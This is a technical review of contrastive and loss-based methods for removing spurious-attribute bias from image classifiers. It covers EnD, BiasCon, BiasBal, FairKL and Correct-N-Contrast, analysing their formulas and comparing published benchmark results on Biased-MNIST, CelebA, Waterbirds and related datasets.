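Even when an augmentation preserves the intended feature, the encoder may not learn it. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows theoretically that an encoder can minimise InfoNCE while suppressing some useful features in favour of others. The paper proposes implicit feature modification, which encourages the encoder to use several features to tell images apart. The paper reports that this method reduces suppression and improves results on downstream tasks without extra computation.

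However, a two-valued attribute cannot solve the self-supervised task alone. With 256 random negatives, knowing only whether the background is land or water reduces the number of possible matches from 257 to about 129. This lowers the best achievable loss from 5.55, the loss from random guessing, to 4.86, and the encoder has to learn other features to reduce it further. A self-supervised encoder may therefore learn both the bird and the background, and training a head on biased labels then determines which of them the classifier uses. In SupCon, by contrast, the background satisfies most of the comparisons in the bird example.

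Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, compared three self-supervised methods with ERM on faces from UTKFace and CelebA. SimCLR uses negatives, while VICReg and SimSiam learn only from positive pairs. The table gives accuracy on conflicting samples, with unbiased accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Gender, biased by age | Race, biased by gender | Heavy make-up, biased by gender |
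|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.4% (71.0%) | 65.7% (79.5%) | 54.2% (74.1%) |
| SimCLR | 36.4% (66.3%) | 56.3% (74.2%) | 46.9% (69.8%) |
| VICReg | 32.3% (64.6%) | 51.0% (71.3%) | 48.6% (71.9%) |
| SimSiam | 28.2% (62.6%) | 48.5% (69.8%) | 39.9% (66.7%) |

All three self-supervised methods did worse than ERM on conflicting samples. If half of each unbiased test set is aligned, SimCLR's accuracy on the aligned half was within about 1.3 points of ERM's, so almost all of the accuracy gap between them came from conflicting samples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because ERM trained the whole network with labels, while the self-supervised methods used labels only to train a linear head on a frozen encoder.

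Park and colleagues left benchmarks from their earlier analysis out of this comparison because SimCLR was already insensitive to the biased attribute on them. That analysis included coloured digits, and standard augmentations can change a digit's colour. The face datasets were therefore selected as cases where the bias survives augmentation, so the results do not represent self-supervised training on biased data in general.

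## Contrastive methods when the biased attribute is known

SupCon pulls a waterbird over water mostly towards other waterbirds over water, because few of its positives show a different background. If every training image is labelled with the biased attribute, here the background, as well as its class, a loss can use both labels to choose which images to pull together and which to push apart. EnD, BiasCon and FairKL each do this differently, while bias-balanced learning uses the same labels to adjust the classification loss. All four methods need attribute labels only during training.

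### EnD: two penalties on similarity

Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss and add two penalties on the encoder's output. A disentangling penalty pushes apart samples that share an attribute, and an entangling penalty pulls together samples of the same class with different attributes. Let *g*<sub>ij</sub> be the cosine similarity of samples *i* and *j* in a batch, *a*<sub>i</sub> the attribute of sample *i*, and *b* any value that the attribute can take. *J*(*i*) is the set of samples that share the class of *i* but not its attribute. With "mean" for the average over the indices written beneath it, the penalties are

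$$R_\perp=\underset{b}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{a_i=a_j=b}{\text{mean}}\ |g_{ij}|,\qquad R_\parallel=1-\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{j\in J(i)}{\text{mean}}\ g_{ij},$$

and training minimises the cross-entropy plus α*R*<sub>⊥</sub> + β*R*<sub>∥</sub>, where α and β are weights. On each batch, the method computes all pairwise similarities and averages their absolute values within each background. It then averages the similarities between images of one class on different backgrounds and subtracts the result from 1.

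Most of the debiasing comes from the entangling penalty. Suppose one encoder maps all images with water backgrounds to one vector and all images with land backgrounds to a perpendicular vector, and another encoder separates waterbirds from landbirds in the same way. On the 1,000 bird images, the disentangling penalty is 1 for the background encoder and 0.905 for the bird encoder, so it barely distinguishes them. The entangling penalty is 1 for the background encoder and 0 for the bird encoder. Tartaglione and colleagues found the same pattern on Biased-MNIST at 99.7% agreement between colour and digit. Unbiased accuracy was 33.4% without penalties, 45.7% with disentangling alone, 75.4% with entangling alone and 83.7% with both.

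With EnD, the network still learns the shortcut first. At 99.5% agreement, accuracy on test images with the training bias approached 100% within a few epochs. Once the cross-entropy had fallen far enough, the penalties dominated the total loss. Accuracy on unbiased images then rose quickly, while accuracy on biased images dipped temporarily.

The 0.905 above shows EnD's main weakness. Even a perfect bird encoder incurs a large disentangling penalty, because most images with the same background also show the same class. The encoder could lower that penalty only by separating images of the same class. Hong and Yang, in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (2021), object that EnD therefore keeps penalising a model that has already learned the class.

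### BiasCon: positives with a different attribute

Hong and Yang replace the two penalties with a contrastive loss called BiasCon. It has the same form as SupCon, but the positives of an anchor are only the samples in *J*(*i*), which share its class and differ in the attribute:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{BiasCon}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j\in J(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}.$$

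The batch holds two altered copies of each of *N* images. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw an ordinary random batch and compute its cross-entropy loss.
2. Draw another batch in which samples with rare combinations of class and attribute appear more often, and make two altered copies of each image.
3. For every copy, find the positives with the same class and a different attribute, and compare each with all other copies in the batch.
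4. Average the resulting losses, add the weighted cross-entropy, and update the network.

All samples outside *J*(*i*) act as negatives, including the other altered copy of the anchor and any other samples that share its class and attribute. The loss therefore pushes hardest against the similarity where the bias is strongest, even though separating samples of the same class seems to work against classification. The ordering of distances used these illustrative similarities: 0.95 to a waterbird over water, 0.60 to a waterbird over land, 0.30 to a landbird over water and −0.20 to a landbird over land. With one candidate of each kind and a temperature of 0.07, the loss is about 5.0, and over 99.9% of the push falls on the waterbird over water. If its similarity drops to 0.60, the same as that of the positive (the waterbird over land), the loss drops to 0.70.

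Because BiasCon pushes apart images that belong to the same class, it needs the cross-entropy loss to keep the class together. In the appendix, Hong and Yang (2021) compared joint training with training the encoder by BiasCon alone and fitting the head afterwards. At 99.9% agreement on Biased-MNIST, joint training reached 94.5% unbiased accuracy, even with a weight of only 0.01 on the cross-entropy, while separate training reached 85.4%.

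BiasCon fails when a batch contains no suitable positives. At 99.9% agreement, a random batch of 64 images has a 6% chance of containing any conflicting image. Hong and Yang draw samples in proportion to 1/*p*(*a*|*y*), the inverse of the share of class *y* that has attribute *a*. They cap these weights so that, on this dataset, no image is more than ten times as likely to be drawn as an image of the most common kind. This weighting raises the chance of including a conflicting image to about 47%. But a single conflicting image supplies positives only for anchors of its own class, so the other nine digits have none.

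### Choosing the negatives by attribute

The attribute label can also restrict the negatives. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) proves that learning the attribute lowers the SupCon loss on an idealised dataset in which each class correlates equally strongly with a different attribute value. Its method, FSCL, compares each anchor only with negatives that have the same attribute value. A waterbird over water then has the 25 landbirds over water as negatives, so the model cannot use the background to tell them apart.

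This choice removes the reward for using the background, but 95% of the positives still share the anchor's background. Hong and Yang tested a very similar choice of pairs as a variant of their own loss, though not FSCL itself. Its accuracy on Biased-MNIST was 11.6% at 99.9% agreement and only 35.7% at 99%. They attribute this to most positives having the anchor's colour and few negatives having it. When they instead kept the positives of BiasCon and used only other classes as negatives, accuracy at 99.9% agreement was 81.2%. Changing the positives mattered more than changing the negatives, at least under such a strong bias.

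FSCL also has a version without class labels, whose only positive is another altered copy of the anchor. As *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains, the repulsive part of that loss spreads out the representations of samples with the same attribute value. The debiased contrastive loss ignores the attribute. In the earlier example with 256 negatives and a temperature of 1, both the bird encoder and the background encoder had a loss of 4.99. If all negatives share the anchor's background, the loss is 5.55 for the background encoder and about 5.51 for the bird encoder. This favors the bird encoder only slightly, because 95% of the negatives over water are also waterbirds.

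### Bias-balanced learning

Bias-balanced learning, or BiasBal, changes the cross-entropy loss and makes no comparisons between samples. It needs the scores η that the network gives to the classes and the share *p*(*y*|*a*) of training samples with attribute *a* that belong to class *y*. The loss for one sample is

$$\ell^{\text{BiasBal}}=-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\eta_y+\log p(y|a)\bigr)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\bigl(\eta_{y'}+\log p(y'|a)\bigr)}.$$

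Before training, the method computes the share of each class among samples with each attribute value. During training, it adds the logarithms of the shares for each sample's attribute value to the network's scores and computes the cross-entropy from the sums. At test time, it leaves the logarithms out.

For an image over water, the method adds ln 0.95 = −0.05 to the waterbird score and ln 0.05 = −3.00 to the landbird score. This gives waterbirds a lead of 2.94, which equals the background's weight in the best two-cue predictor. An untrained network that scores both classes equally therefore starts with a loss of 0.199, the lowest that a background-only predictor can reach. Training can then lower the loss further by learning the bird, but not by learning the background. Fazla and Hashemi's second model uses the same addition, but with a biased network's predictions instead of counted shares.

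Hong and Yang prove that if the network's own scores give the right class probabilities for data in which class and attribute are independent, the adjusted scores give the right ones for the biased training data. One can therefore fit the adjusted scores to the biased data in training and use the network's own scores at test time. The proof assumes that images of a given class and attribute look the same in both datasets. The adjustment does not make the intended feature quick to learn, since the initial pull towards the bird is still only 19% of its value in ordinary training from equal scores. The method fails if attribute and class agree perfectly, because the share of the correct class is then 1 and that of every other class is 0, which makes the loss zero for every image, whatever the network does.

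BiasBal can replace the cross-entropy loss in other methods, with mixed results. It raised EnD's accuracy from 59.5% to 77.7% at 99.9% agreement, but lowered it from 94.0% to 88.6% at 99.5%. Hong and Yang found EnD very sensitive to its settings, so they suspect it needed new ones when combined with BiasBal.

### FairKL: matching two distributions of distances

Even when the contrastive loss is low, positives that share the anchor's biased attribute (bias-aligned) can be closer to the anchor than positives that don't (bias-conflicting). Barbano and colleagues designed FairKL to remove this ordering. Requiring all positives to be equally far from the anchor would also remove it, but that condition is very strict. FairKL requires only that the distances to the two groups have similar distributions.

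The inputs are the normalised representations, the class labels and the attribute labels. The computation for one anchor has five steps:

1. Compute the squared distance *d* = 2 − 2*s* to every other sample in the batch, where *s* is the cosine similarity.
2. Split the anchor's positives into those that share its attribute (*b*) and those that do not (*b*′).
3. Compute the mean μ and variance σ² of the distances in each set.
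4. Treat each set as a normal distribution and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is zero only when they are identical.
5. Apply the same procedure to the anchor's negatives, and add the penalties to the contrastive loss.

For the positives, let *r* = σ<sub>b</sub>/σ<sub>b′</sub> be the ratio of the two standard deviations, and δ = (μ<sub>b</sub> − μ<sub>b′</sub>)/σ<sub>b′</sub> the difference in means, measured in standard deviations of the conflicting set. The divergence is then

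$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{r^{2}+\delta^{2}-1}{2}-\ln r.$$

With *R*<sup>FairKL</sup> for the penalty, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{\varepsilon\text{-SupInfoNCE}}+\lambda R^{\text{FairKL}},$$

where α and λ are positive weights. The penalty can also accompany any other loss, including cross-entropy.

Suppose a waterbird over water has a mean distance of 0.2 to other waterbirds over water and 0.6 to waterbirds over land, which correspond to cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. If both standard deviations are 0.1, then *r* = 1 and δ = −4, and the divergence is

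$$\frac{1+16-1}{2}-\ln 1=8.$$

Now suppose the means are equal, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the aligned positives and 0.2 for the conflicting ones. A penalty on the difference in means would be zero. The background still affects the distances, however, because the nearest and the farthest waterbirds both tend to be over land. With *r* = 0.25 and δ = 0, the divergence is

$$\frac{0.0625-1}{2}-\ln 0.25\approx0.92.$$

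The penalty is not symmetric. If the aligned positives had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the conflicting ones 0.05, the divergence would be about 6.1. Barbano and colleagues mention a symmetric alternative, the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the divergences in the two directions and would give about 7.0 in both cases.

### How much the means and variances can remove

Barbano and colleagues show that when EnD's two penalties have equal weight, it constrains only mean similarities. EnD's terms also keep lowering the similarity to samples with the same attribute and raising the similarity to same-class samples with another attribute, even after the two similarities are equal. FairKL's divergence, by contrast, is smallest when they are equal.

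Requiring equal mean distances is still a stronger condition when it holds for every anchor than when it holds for only one. Let *m*<sub>b</sub> and *m*<sub>b′</sub> be the average vectors of waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. The mean squared distance from an anchor *z* to each set is 2 − 2*z*·*m*, so the two distances are equal only if *z*·(*m*<sub>b</sub> − *m*<sub>b′</sub>) = 0. If this holds for every waterbird, averaging over the anchors in each set and subtracting the results gives |*m*<sub>b</sub> − *m*<sub>b′</sub>|² = 0. Both sets then have the same centre, and the background can affect only how the vectors spread around it.

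The experiments fit this calculation. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 2% conflicting samples, a version of FairKL that used only the means reached 39.9% unbiased accuracy, and the full version reached 41.5%. The full version was better in every setting Barbano and colleagues tested, but most of the benefit seems to come from aligning the means.

Assuming that the distances are normally distributed limits how much including the variance helps. Squared distances between normalised vectors lie between 0 and 4, so they cannot be exactly normal. Two sets of distances can also have the same mean and variance but different shapes, and the divergence between them is then zero. This would happen if half of the conflicting positives were at distance 0.2 and half at 0.6, giving a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the aligned distances followed a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean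 and standard deviation.

### Results on Biased-MNIST

The table shows unbiased accuracy on Biased-MNIST at four levels of agreement between colour and digit. BiasCon appears twice because Barbano and colleagues reran it under different conditions.

| Method | Source of result | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Hong and Yang | 11.8% | 62.5% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
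| EnD | Hong and Yang | 59.5% | 82.7% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| BiasBal | Hong and Yang | 76.8% | 91.2% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| BiasCon | Hong and Yang | 94.5% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| BiasCon | Barbano and colleagues | 15.1% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Cross-entropy + FairKL | Barbano and colleagues | 79.9% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE + FairKL | Barbano and colleagues | 90.5% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 97.9% |

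FairKL has the highest accuracy at every level if BiasCon's rerun results are used. With the original results, BiasCon leads at three of the four levels, by four points at 99.9%. Combining BiasCon with BiasBal gave 94.0% accuracy at the 99.9% level in the original experiments, but 30.3% in the rerun, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Barbano and colleagues ran BiasCon without random colour changes or oversampling of conflicting images. Those omissions don't account for the whole difference, because Hong and Yang still reached 86.6% at 99.9% agreement when they tested BiasCon without either. Other differences may have contributed. For example, Hong and Yang reported results from the epoch with the best accuracy on an unbiased validation set, which they built by giving 10,000 images random backgrounds. The ranking of BiasCon and FairKL on this benchmark remains open until someone explains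 the gap of more than 70 points.

EnD is easier to compare across papers. Tartaglione and colleagues reported 52.3% at 99.9% agreement and 83.7% at 99.7%, close to the 59.5% and 82.7% that Hong and Yang obtained. The baseline varied more between the two papers. At 99.7% agreement, ordinary training reached 33.4% in one and 62.5% in the other.

### Regulariser and contrastive loss

Barbano and colleagues combined FairKL with three losses, so one can separate its contribution from that of the contrastive loss. The accuracies are for 99.9% agreement.

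| Loss | Without FairKL | With FairKL |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 79.9% |
| ε-SupCon | 24.4% | 89.5% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2% | 90.5% |

Adding the FairKL regulariser raises accuracy by 57 to 68 points. Replacing cross-entropy with ε-SupInfoNCE raises it by 21 points without FairKL and by 11 points with it. FairKL therefore accounts for most of the debiasing, and the contrastive loss adds a smaller gain. With FairKL, the two contrastive losses differ by one point, which is within the variation between runs.

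The large gain depends on giving the contrastive loss a small weight, α. The best model at 99.9% agreement used α = 0.03 and λ = 0.75. In a separate test without a margin, α = 0.01 gave 89.6% accuracy at λ = 0.5 and 85.0% at λ = 1. With α at 0.1 or 1, accuracy was between 32% and 43%, not much better than without FairKL. At 99% agreement, the best α was 0.1. The best weight therefore depends on the strength of the bias, and choosing it reliably requires some data in which the attribute does not predict the class.

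### Corrupted CIFAR-10 and bFFHQ

On these harder images, Barbano and colleagues compared FairKL with published results from Lee and colleagues, whose method mixes intended and biased features in the representation. The bFFHQ column gives accuracy on conflicting samples, and the other columns give unbiased accuracy for different shares of conflicting samples in the training set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2% | CIFAR-10, 5% | bFFHQ |
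|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.1% | 25.8% | 30.1% | 39.4% | 56.9% |
| EnD | 19.4% | 23.1% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 28.6% | 33.1% | 39.9% | 50.3% | 62.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 30.0% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 51.1% | 63.9% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE + FairKL | 33.3% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 50.7% | 64.8% |

FairKL leads by about three points when only 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images conflict with the bias. At the other three CIFAR-10 settings it matches or slightly trails the method of Lee and colleagues, and on bFFHQ it leads by about one point. This result is modest because FairKL needs attribute labels, while the method of Lee and colleagues and Learning from Failure do not. EnD also needs them, but it does no better than ordinary training on bFFHQ and does worse at three of the four CIFAR-10 settings.

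On bFFHQ, Barbano and colleagues also used batches of 256 images, where Lee and colleagues used 64, and added a penalty on large weights. These changes alone did not help, since the contrastive model without FairKL scored 54.8%. FairKL added 10 points to that score.

Barbano and colleagues left out the projection network that usually follows the encoder in contrastive training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting samples, adding one lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 32.8%. They applied the contrastive loss after the projection and FairKL before it, so the two no longer acted on the same vectors, which they suggest as one possible reason for the drop in accuracy.

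### Results on face photographs

Hong and Yang tested their methods on faces from CelebA and UTKFace with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on conflicting samples, with unbiased accuracy in brackets. "Separate heads" is a non-contrastive method that trains one head for each value of the attribute and combines their outputs.

| Method | Blond hair, biased by gender | Heavy make-up, biased by gender | Gender, biased by race | Gender, biased by age |
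|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% (79.0%) | 55.2% (76.0%) | 79.1% (87.4%) | 46.5% (72.3%) |
| EnD | 76.4% (86.9%) | 53.3% (74.8%) | 81.6% (88.4%) | 47.9% (73.2%) |
| Separate heads | 86.3% (90.9%) | 53.8% (74.3%) | 89.1% (88.9%) | 60.0% (75.6%) |
| BiasCon | 85.1% (90.0%) | 61.3% (77.5%) | 88.8% (90.3%) | 61.7% (75.7%) |
| BiasBal | 87.4% (91.1%) | 57.5% (76.0%) | 89.9% (90.4%) | 76.7% (78.8%) |
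| BiasCon + BiasBal | 87.2% (91.4%) | 63.5% (78.6%) | 89.2% (91.0%) | 71.7% (79.1%) |

BiasBal beats BiasCon on conflicting samples in three of the four tasks, although it only adjusts the cross-entropy. On Biased-MNIST, BiasCon did better. The advantage of contrastive comparisons on coloured digits does not necessarily carry over to faces, where the encoder also starts with useful features from pretraining.

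The results for heavy make-up are based on little data, since only 163 training images show men with heavy make-up. They also show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a method's gain. Tartaglione and colleagues reported 53.7% for EnD on the conflicting samples of this task, against 33.8% for ordinary training, a gain of about 20 points. Hong and Yang obtained almost the same figure for EnD, 53.3%, but 55.2% for ordinary training, so they found no gain.

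In the race task, BiasBal with BiasCon had the highest unbiased accuracy, but BiasBal alone treated racial groups more equally. Hong and Yang measured how much the rate of predicting one gender differed between racial groups among people of the same true gender. The average gap was 16.5 points for ordinary training, 3.5 for BiasBal with BiasCon and 1.3 for BiasBal alone.

### Batches without conflicting positives

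All the methods that compare samples need conflicting positives in the batch. Without them, EnD is left with only its disentangling penalty, which Tartaglione and colleagues found to be the weaker of its two terms. BiasCon has no samples to pull towards the anchor, and FairKL has no second distribution to match.

FairKL also divides by the standard deviation of the conflicting distances, which is zero when there is only one conflicting positive. On Biased-MNIST at 99.9% agreement, a batch of 256 images contains about 26 of each digit, and only about one batch in 300 has two conflicting images of the same digit. If the anchor is itself the conflicting image, all other images of its class are usually conflicting relative to it, so the aligned set is empty. An implementation can avoid most of these cases by pooling the distances from all anchors in the batch before computing the means and variances.

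Oversampling conflicting images helps when they are very rare but can hurt when they are slightly more common. Without altered copies, it raised BiasCon's accuracy from 86.6% to 89.4% at 99.9% agreement but lowered it from 95.4% to 93.8% at 99.7%. Hong and Yang think oversampling makes the network learn features that suit only the few repeated images. Adding altered copies, which vary those images, brought accuracy to 94.5% at 99.9% agreement and 97.0% at 99.7%. No sampling scheme helps if the training set contains no conflicting images.

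### Several attributes and continuous attributes

"Aligned" and "conflicting" become ambiguous when images have several biased attributes. Suppose the bird photographs vary in background and in time of day. Two photographs of waterbirds over water, one taken by day and one at night, conflict in time of day but not in background. If BiasCon treats each combination of background and time of day as one attribute value, it counts this pair as positive, and an encoder can place the two images close together while still using the background. Separate penalties for each attribute avoid this but may work against each other, because a positive that conflicts in one attribute may be aligned in the other.

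The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five two-valued attributes and two classes make 64 groups, many of which may be missing from a batch or from the whole dataset. *Collateral-Free Learning of Deep Representations*, Barbano's doctoral thesis covering both EnD and FairKL, lists removing multiple biases as future work.

EnD, BiasCon and BiasBal need an attribute with separate categories, so a continuous one such as age has to be divided into bins. For UTKFace, Hong and Yang put people aged 10 or under in one bin and those aged 20 or over in the other, and excluded everyone in between. With a single cut at 20, a 19-year-old and a 20-year-old would count as conflicting, while a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would count as aligned.

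FairKL can use degrees of similarity instead of bins. Barbano and colleagues give each positive a weight *w* for how closely its attribute resembles the anchor's. The distance to that positive then counts with weight *w* towards the aligned statistics and 1 − *w* towards the conflicting ones. They use this version with attributes estimated by a model, but one could also compute the weights directly from recorded ages.

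The published formula divides both weighted sums by the batch size, which can distort the means when conflicting positives are rare. Suppose 100 positives all lie at distance 0.3, and 95 of them have weight 1 and five have weight 0. Dividing by 100 gives means of 0.285 and 0.015, although the attribute has no effect on the distances. Dividing each sum by its own total weight gives 0.3 for both.

Newer methods still use coloured digits as a test. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) presents ConTeX, a loss motivated by the argument that SupCon's same-class positives can create shortcuts. The paper evaluates ConTeX on Biased-MNIST, again comparing it with methods that train on attribute labels. Each image in that dataset has a single known attribute with ten discrete values, so the dataset doesn't test combinations of attributes or continuous attributes.

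## Contrastive methods when the biased attribute is unknown

BiasCon and FairKL need a label for the biased attribute of every training image. Many datasets lack these labels, and sometimes nobody knows which attribute causes the errors. Methods for this case usually begin by training a model that is likely to learn the shortcut, then use its outputs as pseudo-labels for the attribute. For example, if a network recognises waterbirds by the water, a waterbird that it classifies as a landbird is probably over land. The pseudo-labels sort images by whatever the model relied on, which is enough to choose pairs for a contrastive loss, even though they don't identify the attribute as the background.

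### Correct-N-Contrast

The best-known contrastive method of this kind is Correct-N-Contrast, by Zhang and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Train an ERM model on the class labels, with a large weight penalty or few epochs so that it does not memorise the conflicting samples.
2. Save its prediction *ŷ* for every training sample.
3. Draw an anchor, *M* positives with the anchor's class but a different prediction, and *N* negatives with a different class but the anchor's prediction.
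4. Update a new network with a weighted sum of two losses, where λ lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{SupCon}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{cross-entropy}}.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new anchors.

The contrastive term trains only the encoder, while the cross-entropy term trains both the encoder and the head. Unlike BiasCon, the method does not push the anchor away from samples that share both its class and its (estimated) attribute.

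In the experiments, *ŷ* comes from clusters instead of the first model's head. Zhang and colleagues compress the last-layer representations to two dimensions, form as many clusters as there are classes, and match clusters to classes to maximize training-set accuracy. On Waterbirds, these clusters aligned with the backgrounds more closely than the head's predictions did.

### One anchor through a batch

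Suppose the first model's predictions match the background on all 1,000 bird images, and the anchor is a waterbird over water. With the Waterbirds settings, the method draws 17 positives from the 25 waterbirds over land and 17 negatives from the 25 landbirds over water. Using the background to judge whether two birds share a class is now wrong in every comparison, whereas in SupCon it was right in 95% of them.

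At the temperature of 0.1 used on Waterbirds, an encoder that maps images with water backgrounds to one vector and images with land backgrounds to the opposite vector has a contrastive loss of about 22.8 for this anchor. An encoder that maps waterbirds to one vector and landbirds to the opposite vector has a loss of 2.8, the lowest possible with 17 positives.

The method then swaps the roles, making one of the waterbirds over land the anchor. Its positives are the original anchor and 16 more waterbirds over water, and its negatives are 17 landbirds over land. Without this swap, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, although the results without it varied by 3.6 points between runs.

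The complete batch has 68 images, 17 from each of the four groups. The cross-entropy loss therefore trains on balanced groups, which is already an effective remedy. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, ERM on equal-sized groups, built with true group labels, reached 89.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Some of the benefit of Correct-N-Contrast may thus come from its sampling rather than its contrastive loss. There is some evidence that the contrastive loss also helps. In a test on coloured digits, increasing λ from 0.2 to 0.8 raised worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 77.4%, though results varied by nearly three points between runs.

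### The alignment theorem

Zhang and colleagues justify the choice of positives with a theorem about alignment. For two groups of the same class, the alignment loss is the average Euclidean distance between a representation from one group and a representation from the other. *L*<sub>align</sub>(*y*) is the largest such value among the groups of class *y*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\text{wg}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\ \le\ B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}(y)+\max_{g}\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

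The left side is the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss within the class. *B* limits the size of the head's weight matrix, *C*<sub>1</sub> limits how fast the loss can change with the head's output, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is the largest possible loss. |*G*<sub>y</sub>| is the number of groups in the class, and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training samples in group *g*.

The proof first bounds the difference between the two groups' training losses. If two representations are a distance *d* apart, a linear head of limited size gives them losses that differ by at most *BC*<sub>1</sub>*d*, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average.

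That second term is large for the groups that matter most. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds over land. With two groups per class and 95% confidence, the term is

$$C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/0.05)}{56}}\approx0.73\,C_2,$$

while the gap itself can never exceed *C*<sub>2</sub>. Even perfect alignment would therefore guarantee very little for waterbirds. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA the term is about 0.15 *C*<sub>2</sub>, and to bring it down to 0.1 *C*<sub>2</sub> the smallest group would need about 2,950 samples. The proof also treats the model as fixed before anyone draws the samples, although training fits the model to those same samples. Cross-entropy, finally, has no upper limit unless one restricts the network's outputs.

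The theorem limits only the gap, so the error itself can still be high. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has perfect alignment and no gap, but it cannot tell the classes apart. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that minimises the alignment loss directly and leaves out the negatives. On Waterbirds it cut the alignment loss from 0.60 to 0.22, but the representations contained less information about the class and much more about the background. The published average accuracies for this test are lower than the worst-group accuracies, which is impossible, so the two columns are probably swapped. If so, direct alignment reached 82.3% worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, compared with 88.5% and 88.8% for the full method.

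### Results and the cost in average accuracy

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. JTT also trains without group labels, unlike Group DRO. In the coloured digits, 99.5% of the training images are aligned.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 0.0% (20.1%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
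| JTT | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 74.5% (90.2%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 77.4% (90.9%) | 68.9% (81.7%) |
| Group DRO | 89.9% (92.0%) | 88.9% (93.9%) | 78.5% (90.6%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

On the three image datasets, Correct-N-Contrast's worst-group accuracy is within about 1.5 points of Group DRO's. Its average accuracy is 6.4 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds and 5.0 points lower on CelebA. On CelebA, Group DRO achieves practically the same worst-group accuracy with an average only one point below ERM's.

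Correct-N-Contrast is weakest on CivilComments, where it loses more than ten points of average accuracy and does no better than JTT on the worst group. Its lead over JTT on Waterbirds depends on the source of the JTT result. Kirichenko and colleagues report 86.7% for JTT, which would reduce the lead from 4.7 points to 1.8.

All of these scores depend on group labels. Zhang and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the first model, based on the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy, and to tune the second. *NeuronTune* (2025) therefore classes methods of this type as semi-supervised. "Unknown" here means that the training set has no attribute labels, even though the attribute itself has been identified.

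### Choice of pairs and errors in the pseudo-labels

In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the rules for choosing pairs. The table also gives the mutual information between the representation and the biased attribute.

| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds, worst group | Information about background | CelebA, worst group | Information about gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By class only (SupCon) | 62.3% | 0.484 | 61.5% | 0.322 |
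| Negatives by class only | 82.2% | 0.160 | 79.2% | 0.238 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1% | 0.016 | 75.0% | 0.213 |
| Full method | 88.5% | 0.002 | 88.8% | 0.145 |

Choosing positives with a different prediction adds about 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Choosing the negatives as well adds another six points on Waterbirds and ten on CelebA. Hong and Yang also found that the positives mattered more when they ran tests with known attributes. On CelebA, even the full method leaves a fair amount of information about gender in the representation.

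Adding a projection network between the encoder and the contrastive loss also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, to 82.4%, and training the encoder and head separately lowered it to 84.0%. Adversarial removal based on the same kind of pseudo-label did far worse, at 37.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversary aligned the two backgrounds without regard to class.

One experiment tested the effect of wrong pseudo-labels by giving both Correct-N-Contrast and JTT the true colour labels of the coloured digits, with each label replaced at random with probability *p*.

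| Worst-group accuracy | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 78.4% | 70.2% | 53.8% | 43.6% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 80.6% | 76.5% | 61.3% | 53.2% |

Only 0.5% of these digits conflict with their colour, so even a small error rate does a lot of damage. At *p* = 0.01, most of the images that seem to conflict are aligned, and at *p* = 0.25 about 98% are. The contrastive method still scores well above ERM at *p* = 0.25, and its score drops less than JTT's at each step.

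For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor measure of pseudo-labels. On Waterbirds, the first model identified the background with 94.7% accuracy. If Zhang and colleagues measured this on the training set, guessing the background from the class label would have been 95% accurate. Precision and recall on the conflicting samples are more informative.

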